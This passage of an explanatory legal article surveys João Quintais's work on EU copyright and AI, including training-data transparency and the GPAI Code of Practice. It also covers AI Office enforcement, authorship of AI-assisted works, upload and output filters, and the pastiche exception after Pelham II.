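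Quintais praised the template proposed by Zuzanna Warso, Maximilian Gahntz and Paul Keller, and disclosed that he had given feedback on it. They wanted providers to state the size of their training data, give details of datasets and sources, and break the data down by, for example, whether they had scraped, licensed or generated it.

The Commission published its template in July 2025. For scraped data, providers must give the period of collection and list the top 10% of domain names by volume of scraped content, with a lower requirement for small companies. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), which breaks the template into checks on each field, shows that providers must also state whether they have signed the Code of Practice and describe how they respected opt-outs before and during data collection.

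A large newspaper could therefore find its domain in a summary and compare the dates with its own opt-out. An illustrator probably could not, because their portfolio site would be too small to appear. A list of domains also does not show where the developer made its copies, so the template is least useful for the question on which Quintais's territorial argument depends. He also points out that a poor summary does not prove unlawful access, since the provider may have broken the transparency rule and still have obtained everything lawfully.

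### The Code of Practice, draft by draft

Quintais, who took part in the discussions on the Code of Practice as an independent expert, thought it might solve the problem of training abroad if providers consented. In the November 2024 post, he welcomed the first draft's "voluntary extraterritoriality", under which providers would agree to offer a model in the EU only if it had complied with EU copyright law throughout its development.

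Quintais particularly liked two measures that were still in the second draft, which he discussed in the January 2025 article. Under the first, providers would check third-party datasets, including whether the people who made them had respected opt-outs, which would partly close the gap around LAION and Common Crawl. Under the second, providers would keep their crawlers away from pirate sites on official watch lists, including lists from outside the EU.

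The third draft no longer mentioned recital 106. In the brief, Quintais found that the draft scaled back the earlier suggestions and could be read in two ways. Providers might still be promising reasonable efforts wherever they or their suppliers crawled, or the promises might apply only within the EU, since the draft did not refer to training abroad. He expected the answer to depend on the final text, who signed it and enforcement.

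The final text appeared in July 2025. Peukert co-chaired the working group behind the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Copyright Chapter*, with Céline Castets-Renard as vice-chair. Its main commitments on training are:

- **Crawling:** Signatories do not circumvent paywalls or other technical protection, whether they crawl themselves or have someone crawl for them.
- **Opt-outs:** Their crawlers follow robots.txt. Signatories also comply with other machine-readable protocols that a standards body has adopted, or that are state of the art, in wide use among right holders and the product of a broad agreement facilitated by the EU.
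- **Pirate sites:** Crawlers avoid websites that courts or authorities in the EU or the European Economic Area recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers.

The final Code drops the second draft's check on third-party datasets. It states only that copyright law continues to apply to material that others scraped, which leaves open the gap that Quintais had wanted to close. It also drops the watch lists from outside Europe. However, Mishcon de Reya's *The general purpose artificial intelligence code of practice* notes that the final Code replaced wording such as "reasonable endeavours" with more prescriptive obligations.

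The Code does not settle the territorial dispute. It includes a warning that signatories should check national law before any relevant act "in the territory of the relevant Member State", which fits Quintais's view. But its crawling commitments cover the World Wide Web and all GPAI models that a signatory places on the EU market, with no exception for crawlers abroad. The more natural reading is that a signatory crawling from Virginia has promised to obey robots.txt. If so, a good part of the voluntary extraterritorial reach survived for the provider's own crawling, though not for datasets it obtains from others.

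In their November 2025 chapter, written after the Code was final, Veale and Quintais find "significant omissions and misstatements" in it, some of which may create a compliance risk for providers that rely on it. Quintais had earlier been much more optimistic, though he was praising the idea of voluntary commitments in drafts whose content later changed.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral said they would sign the Code of Practice, while Meta refused, according to Mishcon de Reya. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were also on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and xAI must still have a copyright policy and show compliance by other means, but they have not made the Code's commitments on crawling.

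### Enforcement by the Commission

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

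Right holders receive none of the money. They can only complain, and the AI Office has now launched a tool for doing so. On 24 August 2026, the Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. His firm represents such providers, so he has seen the process from their side. If he is right, the voluntary Code is becoming the usual measure of compliance, even for companies that refused to sign it.

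The AI Office may have little time for copyright. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 people and also has to deal with security incidents involving AI agents (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

### Regulatory spill-over into copyright cases

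The Act may matter most to right holders in the copyright cases they bring themselves. Quintais predicts a "regulatory spill-over" between the Act and copyright law. The training-content summary bears on whether a provider had lawful access to works, and the copyright policy bears on whether it respected opt-outs. The general TDM exception requires both. If the AI Office is satisfied with a provider's summary and policy, Quintais expects that courts will probably presume that the provider met these conditions.

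Recitals 108 and 109 count against such a presumption because they leave copyright law unchanged. The Code states more explicitly that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law, which is for the courts to interpret. Following the Code is not even conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. Quintais insists elsewhere that recitals are not binding, but these two are consistent with the Act's articles, none of which requires a court to presume anything about copyright.

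Still, the thesis is plausible in a weaker form, in which a judge may treat a provider's conduct under the Act as evidence but not as decisive. It is more convincing when the evidence counts against the provider. If a summary lists a newspaper's domain and the newspaper can show a valid opt-out from the same period, the provider's own summary helps support the newspaper's claim. Good conduct is weaker evidence in the provider's favour, because a crawler may have obeyed every robots.txt file and still have missed an opt-out in a website's terms that a court following Szpunar would accept.

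A right holder who proves infringement can ask for an injunction, which could be more serious for a provider than a fine. Quintais thinks injunctions may threaten providers in the EU more than damages do. A court might in theory order a company to withdraw or destroy a model. Developers do not yet have well-tested methods for removing individual works from a trained model, so the court would have to decide whether such an order was proportionate to the infringement.

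Quintais's argument also implies a territorial limit on spill-over. If his opponents prevail, a company that did all its copying in Japan might be fined under recital 106 for failing to respect European opt-outs. But the training would not infringe European copyright, because the exception that the company failed to satisfy never applied to those copies.

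## Copyright in AI-assisted works and the filtering of content

Quintais wrote about copyright in AI-assisted works before he wrote about AI training. *Copyright and Artificial Creation*, his 2021 article with Hugenholtz, examines when EU law protects "AI-assisted output" and concludes that the existing rules can generally cope with it. The article, which deals with the law as it is rather than as it should be, grew out of a study for the European Commission.

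### The four-step test

No EU directive defines a protected work in general terms, so Hugenholtz and Quintais built their test largely from CJEU case law. Output has to meet four conditions:

1. It belongs to the literary, scientific or artistic domain. Most AI output does, and it is unclear whether EU law makes this a separate requirement.
2. It results from human intellectual effort. This excludes a butterfly's wings and anything a machine produces with no human involvement.
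3. It is original, meaning that a person made free and creative choices. Labour, expense and beauty do not count.
4. It expresses those choices. The person needs a general conception of the work beforehand but need not foresee every detail.

In practice, the last two conditions decide most cases. In *Painer*, a 2011 case about a portrait photograph, the CJEU held that a photographer can make creative choices at several points in the process. Hugenholtz and Quintais apply this to AI by dividing the process into three stages. During conception, a person decides the subject, style and format in some detail; during execution, the system produces drafts; and during redaction, a person selects, corrects and reworks them. Although the machine dominates execution, human choices at the other two stages can be enough for the result to qualify for copyright protection.

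### An image made by prompting, selecting and editing

Suppose a designer needs a poster for a jazz festival. She imagines a trumpet that turns into a staircase, seen from below at night, and describes it to an image generator. She picks one of the four pictures it returns, crops it, repaints the staircase by hand and changes the lighting.

The poster is artistic and took human effort, so it meets the first two conditions. Her idea of a trumpet-staircase is not protected in itself, but detailed decisions about viewpoint and composition count as conception. Choosing one picture out of four also favours protection, though whether selection alone could be enough is controversial. Hugenholtz and Quintais cite the Swiss scholar Max Kummer, who thought an artist could turn a found object into a work by presenting it as art.

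The designer's editing of the poster is the best evidence of her authorship. In a French case about maps made from unprotected satellite photographs, the Court of Cassation accepted choices of colour, contrast and brightness as sufficient for copyright protection. The poster would therefore probably be a work and the designer its author. The generator's developer would not be a co-author, because it did not collaborate with her on the poster.

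If she had typed "jazz poster" and used the first result, she would probably have no copyright. Hugenholtz and Quintais reached that conclusion about the text generators of their time, which continued a sentence the user typed. Even for the edited poster, her copyright covers only her creative contributions. A rival who copied only an unedited, machine-made background might not infringe it.

### Stricter courts and a proposed new right

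Hugenholtz and Quintais ask whether a person made creative choices at any stage. German courts have since asked how far those choices determined the result. The Munich Local Court's judgment of 13 February 2026, *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen*, concerned three logos that a man had generated and an acquaintance had copied. The prompt for one logo was two lines long, and the prompt for another was 1,700 characters long. For the third, he chose one of four suggestions and then asked for changes, such as a more feminine hand.

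The court protected none of them. It required the creative elements in the prompts to dominate the output and found that his instructions mostly left the design to the system or corrected its mistakes. It compared the long prompt to a written commission for a human designer.

The outcome is compatible with the doubt expressed in the 2021 article that a prompt alone would be enough, but the standard is stricter. The comparison with a commission is also less decisive than it sounds because, as Hugenholtz and Quintais point out, Dutch law treats someone who designs a work and directs and supervises its making as the author even if another person carries it out. A client who dictates the composition and supervises each version might meet that standard, unlike one who only asks for "something modern".

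*The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author*, a post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, defends the ruling by contrasting the logos with Gerhard Richter's window in Cologne Cathedral. A computer arranged the window's 11,263 glass squares, but Richter chose the 72 colours, set the rules for mirroring the patterns and changed accidental shapes he disliked. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, likewise asks for sufficient creative control over the final expression. The jazz poster would have a good chance of protection under this standard because the designer repainted part of it herself. If she had only asked the system to "make the staircase more dramatic", her claim would be much weaker.

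The Munich ruling comes from a lowest-tier court, and the judge suspected that the parties were suing partly out of academic interest. But on 2 April 2026 the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court reasoned similarly in preliminary injunction proceedings over a comic-style picture that a dog school's operator had generated from a photographer's underwater shot. According to the law firm D Young & Co, the court required human creative influence on the specific image and found that the generated picture was not a work.

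Other scholars accept that much AI output has no author. Daniel Gervais concludes that copyright cannot protect such output because people have lost control of the creative process. Martin Senftleben and Laurens Buijtelaar, and separately Ana Ramalho, propose a neighbouring right, which does not depend on authorship and which record producers already have. Hugenholtz and Quintais would extend protection only if solid economic evidence showed that its absence harms welfare in the EU.

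That condition is sensible, and the main argument for a new right, that it would encourage investment, now looks weak. The AI music generator Suno had attracted more than 10 million users by May 2024, according to the Munich Regional Court (LG München I 2026), even though the EU had not created such a right. Irish and British law already give copyright in computer-generated works to whoever made the necessary arrangements. Hugenholtz and Quintais find these rules hard to reconcile with EU law if they cover works with no human author.

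### Upload filters under Article 17

Record companies and film studios are usually more worried about copies of their own works than about ownership of AI output. Article 17 of the CDSM Directive makes large content-sharing platforms such as YouTube liable for protected works their users upload. A platform without a licence avoids liability only if it has made best efforts to obtain one and to block the specific works right holders have identified. It must also remove infringing uploads quickly after a notice and try to prevent them from being uploaded again.

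Under Article 17(7), platforms' cooperation with right holders must not prevent lawful uploads, and users must be able to rely on the exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. Users can complain about blocking, and a human must review the decision. However, platforms with millions of uploads have to rely on software that compares files. This software can detect 40 seconds of a film in a video, but it cannot reliably determine whether the video is making fun of the film.

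In *Safeguarding User Freedoms in Implementing Article 17* (2019), Quintais, Frosio and colleagues argued that a platform need only make best efforts to prevent infringement but must actually succeed in protecting lawful uses, so users' freedoms come first when the two conflict. They accepted automated blocking only where an upload looks like an infringement on its face, such as a complete copy of a film. Other matched uploads should stay online until someone has assessed them.

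Right holders wanted platforms to block matches first and deal with mistakes through complaints. They argued that the directive provides a complaint procedure for this purpose and does not limit filters to obvious cases. A platform can restore a wrongly blocked parody, but a film that leaks before its premiere may lose much of its value within hours. That is a good reason to block complete copies quickly, but a poor reason to block short extracts, which rarely replace the film. Delay also reduces the value of a parody about current news.

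Poland had asked the CJEU to annul the blocking duties, arguing that they violated freedom of expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), decided on 26 April 2022, the court upheld them but adopted much of the reasoning of Quintais and his colleagues. It accepted that the duties in practice require large platforms to filter uploads in advance, which restricts expression, but found the restriction justified because the directive limits it. The court held that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. It also held that a platform cannot be required to block content if it would first have to independently assess whether the content is unlawful.

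This means that a complaint procedure is not enough on its own. But the judges did not say how long an extract must be before a filter may block it. German law sets rough thresholds by presuming that certain uses are lawful if they combine less than half of a work with other content and take no more than, for example, 15 seconds of film or 160 characters of text. Such thresholds are arbitrary in borderline cases, but software can apply them, whereas it cannot apply a concept like parody.

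### Platforms' terms and the Digital Services Act

Platforms also restrict content under their own rules. In *How Platforms Govern Users' Copyright-Protected Content*, a 2023 article in Computer Law & Security Review, Quintais, De Gregorio and Magalhães combined legal analysis with a study of terms of service. They collected most versions of the terms that Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had published over about two decades, sorted the provisions on users' content by theme and traced how those provisions changed.

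They found that such rules had been fundamental to the platforms from the start and helped create a system for exploiting what users post. Platforms set these terms almost unilaterally, so a video-maker who dislikes them can do little except leave. The study's long period is a strength, but it covers only the written rules of three companies, so it cannot show how often the companies enforced them or whether smaller platforms behave the same way.

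Article 14 of the DSA limits platforms' power to restrict content. Platforms must explain their restrictions in clear language and have "due regard" to users' fundamental rights when applying and enforcing those restrictions. Fundamental rights normally bind the state, not companies. Quintais, Appelman and Ó Fathaigh argue that Article 14 can give these rights indirect effect between a platform and its users, because a court would interpret the platform's duties in light of them. If a platform deleted a user's satirical song under a vague rule on "unoriginal content", the user could argue that the platform had ignored freedom of expression.

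The argument is plausible, but "due regard" for users' rights does not mean that those rights must prevail. Platforms also have rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, and the duty covers how they apply and enforce their terms more clearly than how they draft them. Quintais and his co-authors accept that Article 14 will achieve little unless regulators and courts use human rights law to define what it requires.

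Working from the Commission's proposal, Quintais and Schwemer (2022) argue in *The Interplay between the Digital Services Act and Sector Regulation* that although the DSA leaves EU copyright law unaffected, it still applies to content-sharing platforms. It applies where Article 17 has no rule or leaves discretion to the member states, and even where Article 17 has a less precise rule. For instance, Article 17 requires a complaint procedure, but the DSA specifies how it should work. The DSA also requires platforms to suspend people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded notices, which gives users some protection against false copyright claims.

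A user who loses an internal complaint to a platform can take the dispute to a certified private body under Article 21 of the DSA. Quintais published work on this procedure in 2026. It is free or nearly free for users, and the platform normally pays the body's fees, so it is a realistic option for someone who would never go to court over a deleted video. Its main weakness is that the decisions do not bind the platform. Quintais advises one of these bodies, so he is involved in the system he studies.

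### From training opt-outs to output filters

Quintais has warned that the tools developers use to respect training opt-outs could become filters on AI output. A developer that holds digital fingerprints of reserved works can use them to remove those works from its training data, but also to check everything its model generates. Filtering output this way would extend the opt-out too far, because opting out of training does not affect anyone's right to quote or parody a work.

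Signatories to the final Code of Practice already commit to appropriate and proportionate technical measures that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content "in an infringing manner". They also commit to prohibiting infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warning users against such uses in the documentation. These commitments apply whether the signatory uses the model in its own product or supplies it to another company.

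The words "in an infringing manner" should leave room for quotation and parody, but a filter that looks for matching text cannot apply that distinction. The Code gives right holders a way to complain but gives none to users whose requests a model refuses. Article 17 of the CDSM Directive does not help these users either, because it covers platforms that store and share users' uploads, and a chatbot that refuses to write a parody is not blocking an upload.

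*GEMA v Suno* gives providers a stronger reason to filter. GEMA's side tested the generator by entering the original lyrics, title and musical style of six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool", and submitting each prompt between four and 176 times. On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court found that the results contained recognisable creative elements of the songs' music, although the prompts had not specified any melody.

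SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), a law firm summary, reports that LG München I held Suno, not its users, responsible because such open-ended prompts did not control the specific output. The Munich Local Court had denied the logo-maker authorship for much the same reason. LG München I also rejected Suno's argument that a provider cannot infringe if it follows the Code. Its order covers adaptations as well as exact copies, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. A provider in that position will probably block too much rather than too little.

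Output filters would not have been enough for Suno, because the court also found infringing copies inside the model. The court applied US law to the training copies made in the United States, as Quintais's reading of the Rome II Regulation requires, and rejected the fair use defence. A special German rule for collective management organisations gave it jurisdiction over that claim, so the ruling does not resolve his doubts about whether other right holders could sue in Europe over training abroad. The judgment is not final.

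### Pastiche after *Pelham II*

How much lawful expression such filters would block depends partly on the exception for pastiche. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) defined the term on 14 April 2026 in *Pelham II* (C-590/23), a dispute over a 1997 song that looped a two-second rhythm sample from the band Kraftwerk. According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), a pastiche evokes an existing work, differs noticeably from it and uses some of its protected elements in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with it. The dialogue can be an open imitation of style, a tribute, humour or criticism. Hidden imitation and plagiarism do not qualify, and the exception does not cover every creative reuse.

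A work can be a pastiche even if its maker did not intend one, as long as someone who knows the original can recognise it as a pastiche. In TechnoLlama's *Pastiche or cliche*, Guadamuz argues that this removes a major obstacle for AI output, since a model has no intentions. He thinks the definition could cover a substantial share of what image generators produce, such as a llama in the style of Gustav Klimt or Superman as Caspar David Friedrich might have painted him. Superman is the better test because the character is still protected by copyright, while Klimt died in 1918 and his works are not.

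Guadamuz himself excludes memorised copies and generic pictures that refer to no particular work. Migliore (2026), in *From Sampling to Generative AI*, agrees about memorised copies and expects the three-step test to be the main limit on other output, especially where it competes with the original. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *The pastiche exception in copyright law*, is more cautious and expects courts to focus on the user's creative contribution. If they do, a person who asks for "Superman in fog" and takes the first result may have little creative contribution to show.

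*Pelham II* leaves open whether a picture without a human author can be a pastiche. The judges spoke of "creations" and did not have AI output before them. D Young & Co reports that in the Düsseldorf dog case, the court refused to apply a German rule on free adaptations because the AI image was not itself a work. A court could reason the same way about pastiche, and the 2021 test would then help decide whether a user has a defence as well as a copyright. The objective test in *Pelham II* supports the opposite result, because it depends on what an informed viewer recognises and not on how the picture was made.

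The Decoder's *German court rules AI comic adaptation of copyrighted photo doesn't violate the original* explains that a photographer lost her case in Düsseldorf because the comic had not taken the protectable elements of her photograph, such as framing, perspective and lighting. Much AI output that imitates only a style or a subject is lawful for the same reason and needs no copyright exception.

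The legal position of output that uses protected elements can depend on where it appears. Article 17 of the CDSM Directive requires every member state to let users rely on the pastiche exception when they upload to a platform, but elsewhere the exception is optional under the 2001 directive. A generated Superman could therefore be safe from blocking on YouTube in a country where the company that generated it has no pastiche defence. The most useful precedent for the filter inside the generator is *Poland v Parliament and Council*. If courts applied its reasoning to AI providers, they could not require a filter to block output whose lawfulness depends on an independent assessment of pastiche, but they could still require it to block near-verbatim copies.
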